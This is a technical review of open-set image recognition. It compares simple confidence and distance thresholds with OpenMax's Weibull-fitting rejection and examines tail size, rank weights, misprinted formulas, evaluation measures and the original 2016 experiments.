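# Weibull-fitting rejection against simple thresholds: tail-size sensitivity and later re-evaluations of OpenMax

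## Rejecting unknown classes: simple thresholds and the OpenMax fit

Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Ordinary image classifiers only do the sorting. A classifier trained on labelled photographs of a thousand kinds of object, for instance, assigns every photograph to one of the thousand, whatever the photograph shows. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a digit classifier that labels a letter as one of the ten digits.

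The simplest way to reject unknown classes is to take a number the network already computes, such as its confidence in its top answer, and reject any input for which that number is too low. OpenMax, a more elaborate method from 2015, fits a statistical distribution to the training images that lie farthest from the average of their class, then uses the fit to move part of the network's score to an extra answer, "unknown". Both methods are postprocessors, scoring rules that work on an already trained network.

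Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the task its formal statement in 2013. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a survey, explain it through "open space", the region far from all training data. Let f(x) be 1 where the system names a known class and 0 where it rejects. The open space risk is then the share of the accepted region that lies in open space O, out of the whole space S:

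R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

A good system keeps this risk low while still classifying the training data well. Geng and colleagues separate the task from an older one, classification with a reject option, in which a system gives no answer when it cannot choose between known classes. For example, a dog classifier might reject a blurry photograph that could show either of two breeds. A photograph of a toaster is a different problem, because uncertainty between breeds does not show that the right answer is missing from the list.

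The experiments use three kinds of class. Known classes are the ones to recognise. Negative classes appear in training or validation only as examples of what to reject, and unknown classes first appear at test time.

### Why softmax always names a class

A typical network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, written φ. A last linear layer W converts the features into one raw score per class, the logits: z = Wφ. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

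p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A softmax normalizes over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to 1. As Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, it therefore cannot return "none of these".

Softmax also discards the absolute size of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 9, 6 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 3, 0 and −5. An image that activates the network weakly can therefore get the same confidence score as one that activates it strongly.

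In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its top probability averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. Taken at face value, the top probability is therefore nearly useless as a measure of confidence. But a threshold depends only on how the scores are ordered, and correctly classified digits outscored the noise in about 90% of random pairs.

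### Three scores, one threshold

Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write every postprocessor in one form. It produces a predicted class k and a score γ, where a high score suggests a known class. Given a threshold θ, the system answers k if γ ≥ θ and "unknown" otherwise. The simple rules differ only in the score:

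- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): γ = max_c p_c.
- Max-logit: γ = max_c z_c.
- Distance to the class mean: γ = −‖v − μ_k‖, where v is the input's activation vector at some layer and μ_k is the average of that vector over the correctly classified training examples of class k. The minus sign makes nearby inputs score high.

MSP is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Three years later, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) made the case for max-logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Large datasets contain many classes that look alike, so a network that recognises a dog may split its probability among several similar breeds, and MSP then rejects a familiar image. Max-logit avoids this problem because the largest logit does not shrink just because a second logit is also large. On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, switching from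 MSP to max-logit raised the average AUROC (defined below) from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten quite different classes, it rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, adopted max-logit for another reason: unknown images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, and softmax loses much of the information in that length. Dhamija and colleagues had measured the effect on a small digit network, where feature vectors averaged 94.9 in length for digits and 32.3 for characters from an unfamiliar script. The pattern may not be universal, since van den Bergh and colleagues report that the team that developed PostMax, a later method, found longer vectors for unknown images on large-scale data.

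The distance rule takes slightly more work because it requires computing the means. Bendale and Boult (2015) considered it but did not adopt it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, which introduced OpenMax and appeared at a conference in 2016. In earlier work, they had first trained the feature space to make distances comparable across classes, so that one cutoff could serve for all. Distances in raw network activations are not comparable in this way. A distance that is normal for a loosely clustered class may be extreme for a tight one, so they wanted a separate model for each class.

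That is a fair objection to a single cutoff but a weaker argument for a Weibull fit, because each class could have its own simple cutoff, such as the distance that only 1% of its training examples exceed.

### OpenMax, step by step

The first half of the procedure happens once, after training.

1. For each known class c, average the activation vectors of its correctly classified training examples. This gives the class mean μ_c.
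2. Measure the distance from each of those examples to μ_c and keep the η largest. This η is the tail size; Bendale and Boult settled on 20.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the kept distances. It has a shift τ, a scale λ and a shape k, and its cumulative distribution function, for distances d above τ, is

F_c(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_c)/λ_c)^k_c)

OpenMax treats F_c(d) as the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier. The value is near 0 when d is typical for the class and near 1 when d exceeds almost every distance in the tail.

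The choice of a Weibull comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of independent draws converges to a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution is a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a reversed Weibull. Only the reversed Weibull has a finite upper bound. Distances between bounded activations also have one, so a Weibull is a natural guess for the distribution of a class's largest distances. Geng and colleagues observe that the theory gives no principled way to choose how many distances to include in this tail.

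The second half runs on every new input.

4. Rank the classes by logit and take the top α. For the class in rank i, compute the weight w_c = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_c(d_c), where d_c is the input's distance to that class's mean. All other classes get a weight of 1.
5. Multiply each logit by its weight. Add up everything that the weights removed, Σ_c z_c(1 − w_c), and make that sum the logit of a new class, "unknown".
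6. Apply softmax to the enlarged list. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability falls below a threshold ε.

Step 4 of the paper's printed algorithm appears to contain an error. It uses the bare exponential where the accompanying text specifies the cumulative distribution function, F_c. As printed, the step would penalise an input for lying close to the class mean.

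With the same logits of 9, 6 and 1 and α = 3, an input might lie far from the mean of the leading class (F = 0.9) and even farther from that of the runner-up (F = 1). The weights are then 0.4, 0.67 and 1, so the logits become 3.6, 4 and 1, and "unknown" receives the 5.4 + 2 = 7.4 removed from them. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 95%, the same probability that the leading class had without OpenMax. If F for the leading class were 0.05 instead, its logit would drop only to 8.7 and its probability would rise to 99%, because OpenMax would still reduce the runner-up's logit to 4.

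Bendale and Boult kept the confidence threshold in step 6 because the distance test misses some unknown images. They note that an image from an unknown class closely related to a known one can land near the known class's mean while activating the network only weakly. OpenMax therefore applies a fit and then a threshold, so comparing it with MSP shows what the fit adds.

Later evaluations rely even more on the threshold. Bisgin and colleagues score an input using only the revised probabilities of the known classes. The extra logit for "unknown" still affects the score, because a large value lowers the probability of every known class.

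### Which layer, and which distance

The name "OpenMax" now covers more than one method. The 2016 paper measures distance on the "penultimate" layer, counting softmax as the last. In AlexNet this layer is FC8, which holds 1,000 class scores, one per class, for each of ten crops of the image. The distance combines Euclidean and cosine distance.

Bisgin and colleagues and van den Bergh and colleagues instead use the features φ that come before the last linear layer. They measure cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and multiply it by a factor κ:

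d_c = κ(1 − cos(φ, μ_c))

The 2016 version of OpenMax uses only the logits. It can use their whole pattern (whether an apparent hammerhead shark also scores a little for other sharks and for whales, as real ones do), but no information from earlier in the network. The later version fits on features that the last layer may have discarded, while the cosine ignores the length of the feature vector.

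Softmax accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, since raising the top logit only increases the top class's probability. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on OpenMax's "unknown" probability limits open space risk, because their outlier probability grows with distance. A plain cutoff on Euclidean distance also confines the accepted region, so the proof supports using distance but not the Weibull fit in particular. The proof doesn't carry over to pure cosine distance. Bendale and Boult acknowledge in their supplement that a point can lie at a small angle to the mean and still be very far away.

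### How to score a system that may refuse

Researchers have used at least half a dozen measures for this task, and which method does better can depend on the measure. A toy example with ten test images shows how the measures relate. Five images come from known classes and score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The classifier names the right class for all of these except the one at 0.80. The other five come from unknown classes and score 0.85, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

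At a threshold of 0.55, the system accepts four of the five known images, a true positive rate of 80%. It also accepts one of the five unknown images, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. It accepts and correctly labels three of the known images, so the correct classification rate (CCR) is 60%.

**CCR at a given FPR** is the CCR at the threshold where the share of unknown images accepted matches what the user will tolerate. At an FPR of 20%, the toy system has a CCR of 60%; at an FPR of zero, the threshold must rise above 0.85, and the CCR drops to 40%. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the curve of CCR against FPR, and their results show that CCR can depend heavily on the chosen FPR. With softmax scores, a digit network facing an unfamiliar script had a CCR of 90% at an FPR of 10%, 8% at 1%, and zero at 0.1%.

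**The area under the CCR–FPR curve** summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, which is 0.68 in the example. It cannot exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy on known classes, here 80%, so a better classifier can raise it without any improvement in rejection.

**AUROC**, which doesn't use the class labels, is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. The known image scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. The mislabelled image at 0.80 accounts for four of those 21 pairs, and removing them leaves 17 of 25, which is the 0.68 above.

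**The false positive rate at 95% true positives** (FPR95) is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. With only five known images, the threshold must accept all five, so it falls to 0.40. Two of the five unknown images also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. Some papers treat unknown images as the positive class, which can change FPR95 but not AUROC.

Bendale and Boult used **F-measure**, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). They define true positives (TP) as correctly classified known images, false positives (FP) as incorrectly classified known images, and false negatives (FN) as unknown images that the system accepts. Most people would call that last group false positives, but swapping the two labels doesn't change the formula's value. At a threshold of 0.55, the example gives 0.67 if the rejected known image counts as incorrect and 0.75 if it is not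 counted. The result also depends on the mix of images in the test set. Their main experiment used 50,000 known images, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are patterns generated to make a network classify them with high confidence.

Van den Bergh and colleagues report **operational open-set accuracy**. They fix one threshold on validation data, then average the CCR and the share of unknown images rejected, weighted by the numbers of known and unknown test images. With a threshold of 0.55, the toy system would score (60% + 80%)/2 = 70%.

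Researchers disagree about which of these measures to trust. Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" AUROC because it measures only detection and ignores whether accepted images get the right label. They also reject the area under the CCR–FPR curve because many scores round to exactly 1, so some methods have no threshold that reaches a low FPR, and the curves of different methods cover different ranges. Two years later, van den Bergh and colleagues, a team that includes all four people who wrote the 2024 study, made that area one of their two main measures. CCR at a low FPR is probably the most informative measure for someone deploying a system, since it describes a setting they could choose.

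### Equal care

MSP and max-logit have only a threshold to tune, and computing AUROC doesn't require choosing one. OpenMax adds the tail size η, the number of revised ranks α, the choice of distance and, in later code, the multiplier κ, all of which can change its scores. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing η, α and the threshold ε by a grid search on training images and a sample of open-set images. Bisgin and colleagues searched 96 combinations of settings for each network they tested, and van den Bergh and colleagues searched 140.

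Bendale and Boult report a higher F-measure for OpenMax than for thresholded softmax, which could have several causes. The Weibull fit might help, or the distance to the class mean might be enough on its own with any sensible cutoff. The search over settings might have tuned OpenMax to the kind of unknown image in the test, or the softmax baseline might have come from a poorly trained network. Testing whether the fit improves on a threshold tuned with equal care requires comparisons on the same trained network, with the same validation data and the same measure, and ideally with a plain distance threshold as one of the methods.

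## What tail size, distance and number of revised classes do to the score

OpenMax's penalty depends on the outlier probability F, which is zero for distances up to the Weibull shift τ and rises toward 1 beyond it, so OpenMax only penalises inputs farther away than τ. The scale λ sets how quickly F rises, with F reaching 0.63 at a distance of τ + λ for any shape k. When k = 1, F rises fastest right at the shift, while a larger k makes it rise slowly at first and more steeply in the middle.

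The fit determines the three Weibull parameters, so a user can influence them only by choosing which distances to fit.

### Tail size

The tail size η is a count, so the share of a class it covers depends on how many training examples the class has. In the notes to their code, Bendale and Boult describe one ImageNet class with 1,300 training images, 1,224 of which AlexNet classified correctly. Their tail of 20 covers the largest 1.6% of the distances for those 1,224 images. A tail of 1,000, the largest that Bisgin and colleagues tried, would cover 82%. At that size the Weibull is fitted to most of the class, so extreme value theory, which concerns maxima, no longer justifies the fit.

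The same tail size can also affect two classes very differently. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) extended OpenMax with computer-generated examples of unknown classes and trained on 60% of the images in each class. That leaves about 4,200 images for a typical handwritten digit, but only about 300 for the smallest classes in their set of handwritten symbols. A tail of 60 would be 1.4% of the digit's images and 20% of the symbol's, so OpenMax would penalise a much larger share of the smaller class's own members.

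Small tails make the fit noisy. If the shift is known, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape k has a standard error of about 0.78k/√η, where η is the tail size. This is 17% of the shape for 20 distances and 6% for 200. For a shape of 1.5, a 17% error can change an outlier probability from 0.30 to 0.26 or 0.35, depending on the error's direction, even if the scale and shift are exact.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) argue in *MetaMax* that when data are limited, the largest distances from the class mean can misrepresent the class and spoil the fit. Instead of using class means and distances, their method fits a Weibull to the highest logits that a class's training examples give to the other classes. With K known classes, each example supplies K − 1 logits instead of one distance.

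Large tails can instead make OpenMax penalise typical images. A Weibull gives no probability to anything below its shift, so the shift cannot lie above the smallest distance in the tail. Each distance added to the tail is smaller than the ones already there, so the shift has to move inward. Eventually it reaches distances that are ordinary for the class, and OpenMax starts to penalise images there.

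Where the shift lands depends on the software. Bendale and Boult used libMR, a C++ library that Boult, Scheirer and colleagues describe in *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*. It stores the translation applied to the tail before fitting and applies the same one to each test distance. The description gives no rule for the size of that translation. An implementation can place the shift at the smallest tail distance or some way below it, so that distances just short of the tail already receive a small penalty. Bendale and Boult also warn that libMR's fit differs slightly from that of MATLAB's standard function, so a tail size tuned with one package may not carry over exactly to another.

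### An invented example

In this made-up example, a network outputs logits of 10 and 4 for its two classes, and OpenMax revises only the top class, at full weight. The shift of the Weibull fit equals the smallest distance in the tail. With a tail of 20, the fit has a shift of 9, a scale of 1 and a shape of 1.5. With a tail of 200, the shift is 7, the scale 1.8 and the shape 1.8.

Two inputs have these logits. One comes from an unknown class and lies at a distance of 9.5 from the class mean, and the other belongs to the class and lies at a distance of 8.

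| | Tail 20 | Tail 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown input: outlier probability F | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Unknown input: revised logits (top class, runner-up, "unknown") | 7.0, 4, 3.0 | 1.6, 4, 8.4 |
| Unknown input: probability of the top class | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Known input: outlier probability F | 0 | 0.29 |
| Known input: revised logits (top class, runner-up, "unknown") | 10, 4, 0 | 7.1, 4, 2.9 |
| Known input: probability of the top class | 0.997 | 0.94 |

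If the system rejects an input only when "unknown" has the highest probability, it accepts the unknown input with the small tail and rejects it with the large one. The large tail also lowers the known input's score, so a strict confidence threshold might reject that input. Bendale and Boult describe the same trade-off in their supplement, where longer tails make the system reject more unknown images but also more images that belong to known classes.

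For these logits, "unknown" gets the highest score whenever F is above 0.5. F exceeds 0.5 beyond a distance of 9.8 with the tail of 20 and beyond 8.5 with the tail of 200, so in this case OpenMax is a distance cutoff that depends on the tail size.

Both fits give the known input a higher class probability than the unknown one. A threshold of 0.95 on that probability accepts the known input and rejects the unknown one with the small tail, and a threshold of 0.5 does so with the large tail. Comparing two tail sizes at one fixed threshold therefore mostly measures how tail size changes which threshold works.

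### When the fit can change a ranking

Among the inputs that a network assigns to one class, F rises with distance, so sorting them by F gives the same order as sorting them by distance. AUROC, FPR95 and the curve of CCR against FPR depend only on this order. If F were the whole score, the Weibull fit could not separate any inputs within a class that a plain distance threshold cannot.

It could lose some distinctions, though, because F is exactly zero for every input inside the shift. With the tail of 20 above, a known image at a distance of 7 and an unknown one at 8.5 both get zero. AUROC counts that tie as half a success, whereas plain distance ranks the pair correctly. The tie helps when the unknown image is the closer of the two. Ties at zero are worse for anyone who needs a low false positive rate. If 5% of unknown images lie inside the shift, any threshold on F that accepts any images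 will accept that 5%.

Very distant inputs can also tie, because with the tail of 20, F rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic at distances beyond about 15.7.

Any real improvement in ranking must therefore come from something other than the curve itself, possibly from scaling between classes. Suppose a second, tighter class has a shift of 3 and the same scale and shape as the tail-20 fit. An input at a distance of 5 from that class's mean gets an F of 0.94, while an input at a distance of 8 from the looser class's mean gets zero. A single distance cutoff would treat the second input as more anomalous. This problem led Bendale and Boult to fit each class separately.

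Most of that correction comes from the shift and the scale. If two classes have the same shape, F ranks all their inputs by (d − τ)/λ, a standardised distance. A user could compute a similar distance without fitting a Weibull, for example by subtracting one percentile of a class's training distances from d and dividing by the gap between that percentile and a higher one. Beyond the shift and scale, the Weibull form affects the ranking between classes only when their shapes differ, and 20 distances give only a rough estimate of a shape.

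OpenMax can also change the order of inputs by multiplying their logits by a weight that depends on F. Two inputs at the same distance can then get different scores, and a large logit can offset a long distance. The shape of the curve matters even within a class, because it determines how much logit is needed to offset a given increase in distance. With a top logit of 10 and the tail of 20, moving from a distance of 8 to 9 leaves the logit unchanged, while moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by 6.3. But any other increasing function of distance would also create a trade-off between the two. If OpenMax beats both MSP and plain distance, the first explanation to consider is that combining logits with distance helps.

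The revision can also change which known class ranks first. If the logits are 10 and 7 and F is 0.5 for the top class, the revised logits are 5 for the top class, 7 for the runner-up and 5 for "unknown", so the system picks the runner-up with probability 0.79. In an example from Bendale and Boult, softmax correctly labelled a photograph as a police van with probability 0.65, but OpenMax changed the answer to ambulance.

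Implementations also differ in which number they use as the final score. Bisgin and colleagues use the revised probabilities of the known classes. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, a later implementation, the outlier score is the logit of "unknown". The two scores can rank inputs in opposite orders. In an example that ignores the other classes, one input has a top logit of 10, another has a top logit of 3, and both have an F of 0.2. The logit of "unknown" is 2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first looks more like an outlier. The class probabilities are 0.998 and 0.86, so by that measure the second looks more like an outlier. Two studies can therefore report "OpenMax" results from the same fit but test different scores.

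### The rank weight in print and in code

The rank weight, (α − i)/α, makes the penalty largest for the highest-scoring class. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, call it a heuristic. As printed, with ranks counted from 1, the formula always gives the last of the α classes a weight of zero. OpenMax therefore revises only α − 1 classes, and changes nothing when α = 1.

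The released code avoids this by using (α + 1 − i)/α. The printed expression gives the same weights if ranks start at zero, as array indices do in Python, so the difference may be just an off-by-one error.

| α | Rank weights as printed | Rank weights in released code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.9, 0.8, …, 0 | 1, 0.9, …, 0.1 |

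The slip in the printed weights hardly affects the top class when α = 10, but it matters a great deal when α = 2. In that case, the top class can lose at most half its logit, and "unknown" receives only what the top class loses. If the top logit is positive, "unknown" can at most equal it, so the system can reject an input only through the confidence threshold. Ge and colleagues used α = 2 for their experiments on digits, and Bisgin and colleagues included it in their search. Anyone repeating such experiments needs to know which version of the weight the code contains.

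The same printed line contains the error mentioned earlier, a bare exponential in place of the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F. The exponential equals 1 − F, so it swaps the logits of the top class and "unknown" in the invented example with the tail of 200. The unknown input at 9.5 would get a class probability of 0.99, and the known input at 8 would get a probability of 0.94 for "unknown". The line also subtracts the shift from the input instead of from the distance between the input and the class mean, as described in the text.

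Bendale and Boult's proof that OpenMax limits open space risk contains a related slip. It correctly states that F rises with distance, but then concludes that 1 − w falls, where w is the factor that multiplies the logit. Since 1 − w is the rank weight times F, it rises too, and w falls with distance, as the argument requires.

Several later papers repeat the misprinted exponential. Ge et al. and Lyu et al. both copy it into their algorithms but describe it in the text as a CDF. Yoshihashi et al. write "WeibullCDF" on one line and set it equal to the bare exponential on the next. *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024) instead prints the full CDF, F, including its shift, and uses 1 − F as the recalibrated score.

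The released OpenMax code multiplies each logit by 1 minus the product of the rank weight and libMR's outlier score, which matches the paper's text but not its printed line. Published OpenMax results presumably come from code like this, because the printed version would reject the most typical members of every class. A new implementation written from the paper alone could still follow the incorrect line.

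### What the lower ranks add

A larger α brings more classes into the sum that forms the "unknown" logit. The Weibull fit for each class comes from images that belong to that class, so Bendale and Boult expect it to give a meaningful probability only for the top few ranks. They suggest separate fits for different ranks as a possible extension.

An ordinary image of one class may well lie far from the means of all the others, so its F for the runner-up can be close to 1. This usually does little harm because the runner-up's logit is small, but it can do harm when a dataset contains many similar classes.

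Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10, 9, 8, 8 and 7 for five breeds. The dog is typical of the top breed (F = 0) but lies beyond the tails of the other four (F = 1). With α = 5 and the printed weights, OpenMax moves 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 + 0 × 7 = 10.2 from the lower-ranked breeds to "unknown", while the top breed's logit stays at 10. OpenMax therefore rejects the photograph, even though the dog is typical of its breed, because other breeds also had high logits.

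Similar breeds may have means so close together that F stays low for all of them, and then the problem disappears. Whether this happens depends on the network and on the layer used to compute the distances. Bendale and Boult found that raising α above 10 changed little, and they think this is probably because lower-ranked classes have very small logits. That explanation fits a network with 1,000 classes, most of them irrelevant to any given image, but it may not hold for a network trained only on dogs.

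### Negative logits

Multiplying a logit by a weight below 1 lowers it only if it is positive. A negative logit moves up toward zero, so a penalty for being far from a class makes that class more likely. The amount passed to "unknown" is then negative, which makes rejection less likely.

Subtracting 12 from both logits in the invented example shows how bad this can get. They become −2 and −8. Softmax still gives the top class a probability of 0.998. OpenMax behaves quite differently:

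- An input close to the class mean (F = 0) keeps its logit of −2. "Unknown" has a logit of 0, because nothing was added to it, and wins with a probability of 0.88.
- An input far from the mean (F = 0.9) has its top logit raised to −0.2, while "unknown" drops to −1.8. The system accepts it with a probability of 0.83.

With negative logits, OpenMax rejects typical inputs and accepts outliers. Ordinary softmax training does not prevent this, because its loss depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. In practice the winning logit is usually positive, so the problem arises mainly in the lower ranks. A third-ranked class with a logit of −6, an F of 1 and a rank weight of one third would lower the "unknown" score by 2. A classifier with only six or ten classes reaches negative logits after a few ranks, so a large α is riskier there than on ImageNet.

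*VAEMax* (2024), which applies OpenMax to network traffic to detect new kinds of attack, reports the opposite problem. It adds an attenuation rate to the revision formula because, without it, the model classified all traffic as unknown attacks. A tail that reaches too far into the class could cause this, as could the misprinted exponential or a set of negative logits. The attenuation rate would hide the symptom in each case.

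### Length, angle and the multiplier κ

The choice of distance determines whether the length of an activation vector matters. Suppose a class has mean (10, 0) and two inputs have activation vectors (10, 2) and (1, 0.2), which point in the same direction, though the second is a tenth as long.

| | (10, 2) | (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.02 |
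| Cosine distance + 0.1 × Euclidean distance | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Euclidean distance separates two activation vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length, while cosine distance treats them as identical. With a weighted combination of both distances, the separation depends on the weight given to the Euclidean part. Euclidean and cosine distance can rank vectors differently only when the vectors differ in length.

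Whether a distance measure should take vector length into account depends on how the network responds to unknown images. If they activate it weakly, as Dhamija and colleagues found for unfamiliar characters, Euclidean distance can detect them but cosine distance may not. Euclidean distance also penalises vectors much longer than the class mean, which max-logit would rank among the most likely to belong to a known class. That would help on large datasets if unknown images have longer vectors there, as the PostMax paper reports.

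Even with cosine distance, OpenMax still depends on the length of the feature vector, because it rescales the logits, which vary with that length. If the network's last layer has no bias term, shrinking the feature vector to a tenth of its length reduces logits of 10 and 4 to 1 and 0.4, and the top probability falls from 0.998 to 0.65. A weakly activated image can therefore fall below the confidence threshold without any contribution from the Weibull fit.

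Bendale and Boult's combined measure restricts both angle and length, which they describe as finding the closest points inside a "hyper-cone" around the class mean. Yoshihashi and colleagues use plain Euclidean distance but add features to the vector from a part of the network that reconstructs the input, hoping these keep details the classifier throws away. The features with the largest numerical spread then affect the distance most, so the relative scale of the original and added features is another hidden setting.

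The multiplier κ appears only in the later version of OpenMax. If it multiplied training and test distances alike, it would normally cancel out, because the shift τ and scale λ would grow by the same factor and (κd − κτ)/(κλ) equals (d − τ)/λ. So κ can change the result only by stretching the training distances relative to the test distances.

Bisgin and colleagues explain that the distances used in the fit, measured from training images to the mean of their own class, had to be increased to suit the validation and test data. That makes sense, because a network usually clusters its training images more tightly than new images of the same class. Without a correction, the fit would treat many of those new images as outliers. Elsewhere they describe κ as a way to model classes more compactly, but values above 1, the only ones they tried for OpenMax, have the opposite effect if they stretch only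 the training distances.

In the invented example, applying a κ of 1.3 to the tail of 200 raises the shift from 7 to 9.1 and the scale from 1.8 to 2.34. The outlier probability falls from 0.84 to 0.04 for the unknown input at 9.5 and from 0.29 to zero for the known input at 8. Since a larger tail lowers the shift and a larger κ raises it, quite different pairs of settings can give similar scores. This may partly explain why Bisgin and colleagues found no clear trend in the best settings across their datasets and networks.

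## Tests of the settings by the authors of OpenMax and its variants

The formula determines which way each setting moves the score, but measuring how much that matters on real data requires experiments. OpenMax's inventors ran the first ones, and people who had modified it or were promoting a rival ran most of the later ones.

### The 2016 experiment

Bendale and Boult used an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which labels about 57.1% of the validation photographs correctly. Their test set had 80,000 images. The 50,000 images of known classes were ImageNet's validation photographs, and the 15,000 photographs of unknown classes came from about 360 categories in ImageNet's 2010 competition but not the 2012 one. The other 15,000 were fooling images, 15 per class, which an earlier team had produced with an evolutionary algorithm or by gradient ascent on the pixels.

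OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595. It handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than AlexNet with no rejection.

If AlexNet accepts every image, it labels about 28,550 known images correctly and 21,450 incorrectly, and accepts all 30,000 unknown ones, which gives an F-measure of 0.53 under Bendale and Boult's definitions. Rejecting every unknown image and accepting every known one would raise the score only to 0.73, because AlexNet would still mislabel the same 21,450 images. OpenMax's 0.595 is about a third of the way from 0.53 to 0.73. The only other open-set method in the comparison, an older one built on linear classifiers, scored 0.407, which is worse than never rejecting anything.

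OpenMax may also have raised its F-measure by catching AlexNet's mistakes on known classes, which is useful but is a different task from spotting unknown classes. Bendale and Boult noticed that OpenMax often rejected images of known classes that AlexNet had mislabelled, especially photographs of several objects. If a rejected image no longer counts as an incorrect classification, each of these rejections raises the F-measure.

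The fooling images are a bigger problem. They made up half of the unknown images, and their makers had optimised them to get a high softmax probability, the number the softmax baseline relies on. In the paper's examples, softmax gave one fooling image a 1.00 probability of being a baseball and another a 0.98 probability of being a hammerhead shark. OpenMax lowered both to 0.00. Its effect on real photographs was much weaker. It lowered the hammerhead probability of an unfamiliar fish from 0.25 to 0.10, but raised the baseball probability of some rocks from 0.15 to 0.17.

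Bendale and Boult say that OpenMax rejects fooling images much better than real unknown ones. The 3,450 extra correct answers equal 23% of the fooling images, so an advantage on those alone could account for the whole margin. They also plot rejection separately for the two kinds of image, and OpenMax rejects more of both than softmax at the same threshold. But at a given threshold OpenMax generally rejects more known images too. A fair comparison would set the two thresholds so that both methods reject the same share of known images.

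The explanation in "Towards Open Set Deep Networks" of why OpenMax catches fooling images doesn't depend on the Weibull fit. An algorithm that raises the score for "baseball" leaves the scores of related classes in an unnatural pattern, so the activation vector ends up far from the baseball mean. A plain distance threshold could use the same signal. The paper also suggests that many fooling images get a high softmax probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. Lowering those scores would not fool a max-logit threshold. Either threshold might have matched OpenMax on these images, but the experiment included neither.

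OpenMax did worse than softmax on some individual images. It gave a subway train, which belonged to an unknown class, a probability of 0.64 of being a streetcar, compared with 0.52 from softmax. It also rejected a photograph of a gyromitra, a genus of mushroom, that softmax had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.9991.

### The supplement's ablations

In an ablation in their supplement, Bendale and Boult varied the tail size, the number of revised ranks and the distance measure one at a time to measure the effect of each.

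The OpenMax paper tests tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50. Rejection of both fooling images and real images from unknown classes kept rising with tail size, as expected, because a larger tail makes the fit penalise images closer to the class mean. The F-measure peaked at 20 and then fell because OpenMax was rejecting too many images from known classes. The results are plotted without error bars, and the F-measure axis runs only from 0.53 to 0.60, so the differences in F-measure between tail sizes are probably a few hundredths at most.

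These tails cover between 0.8% and 4% of the ImageNet class with 1,224 usable training images. The supplement therefore supports only the claim that a tail size of 20 is a reasonable choice among small tails for this network and this mix of images.

It is also unclear which data they used to choose a tail size of 20. According to the main paper, they chose it through repeated trials on a small held-out set. In the supplement, they instead justify the choice with a plot for the combined set of validation, fooling and open-set images. Both accounts could be true if the two sets of images gave the same result. If they did use the test images to choose 20, this probably contributed little to OpenMax's lead, since OpenMax beat softmax at every tail size they tried.

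In these tests, revising ten ranks worked better than revising five, and going higher brought almost no further gain. However, with the weights in the released code, moving from α = 5 to α = 10 not only adds five classes to the revision but also raises the rank weight of the runner-up from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of the fifth class from 0.2 to 0.6. The improvement could therefore come from stronger penalties among the first five classes instead of from the extra classes. Keeping the first five weights fixed while adding more classes would have separated the two effects.

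Bendale and Boult compared Euclidean distance, cosine distance and a weighted combination of the two. The combination did marginally better than either distance alone. All three were tested with a tail of 20 and ten revised ranks, the settings of the main experiment, which used the combination. Either single distance might have done better with a tail size chosen for it. The plots also label the curves for the single distances "open set" but the curve for the combination "fooling detector". This may be only a leftover label, but if it is accurate, the three curves don't come from the same test. With differences this small, the safest reading is that the choice of distance hardly mattered here.

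### Larger tails on handwritten characters

Two later groups tried tail sizes above 50, on much smaller images. Ge and colleagues, who train on generated examples of unknown classes, found that accuracy on unknown digits kept improving up to a tail size of 60. Large tails worked badly on their set of handwritten symbols, which they attributed to the poor quality of the generated symbols. Another possible cause is that they picked the best threshold separately for each tail size, so a looser threshold could have offset a stricter fit.

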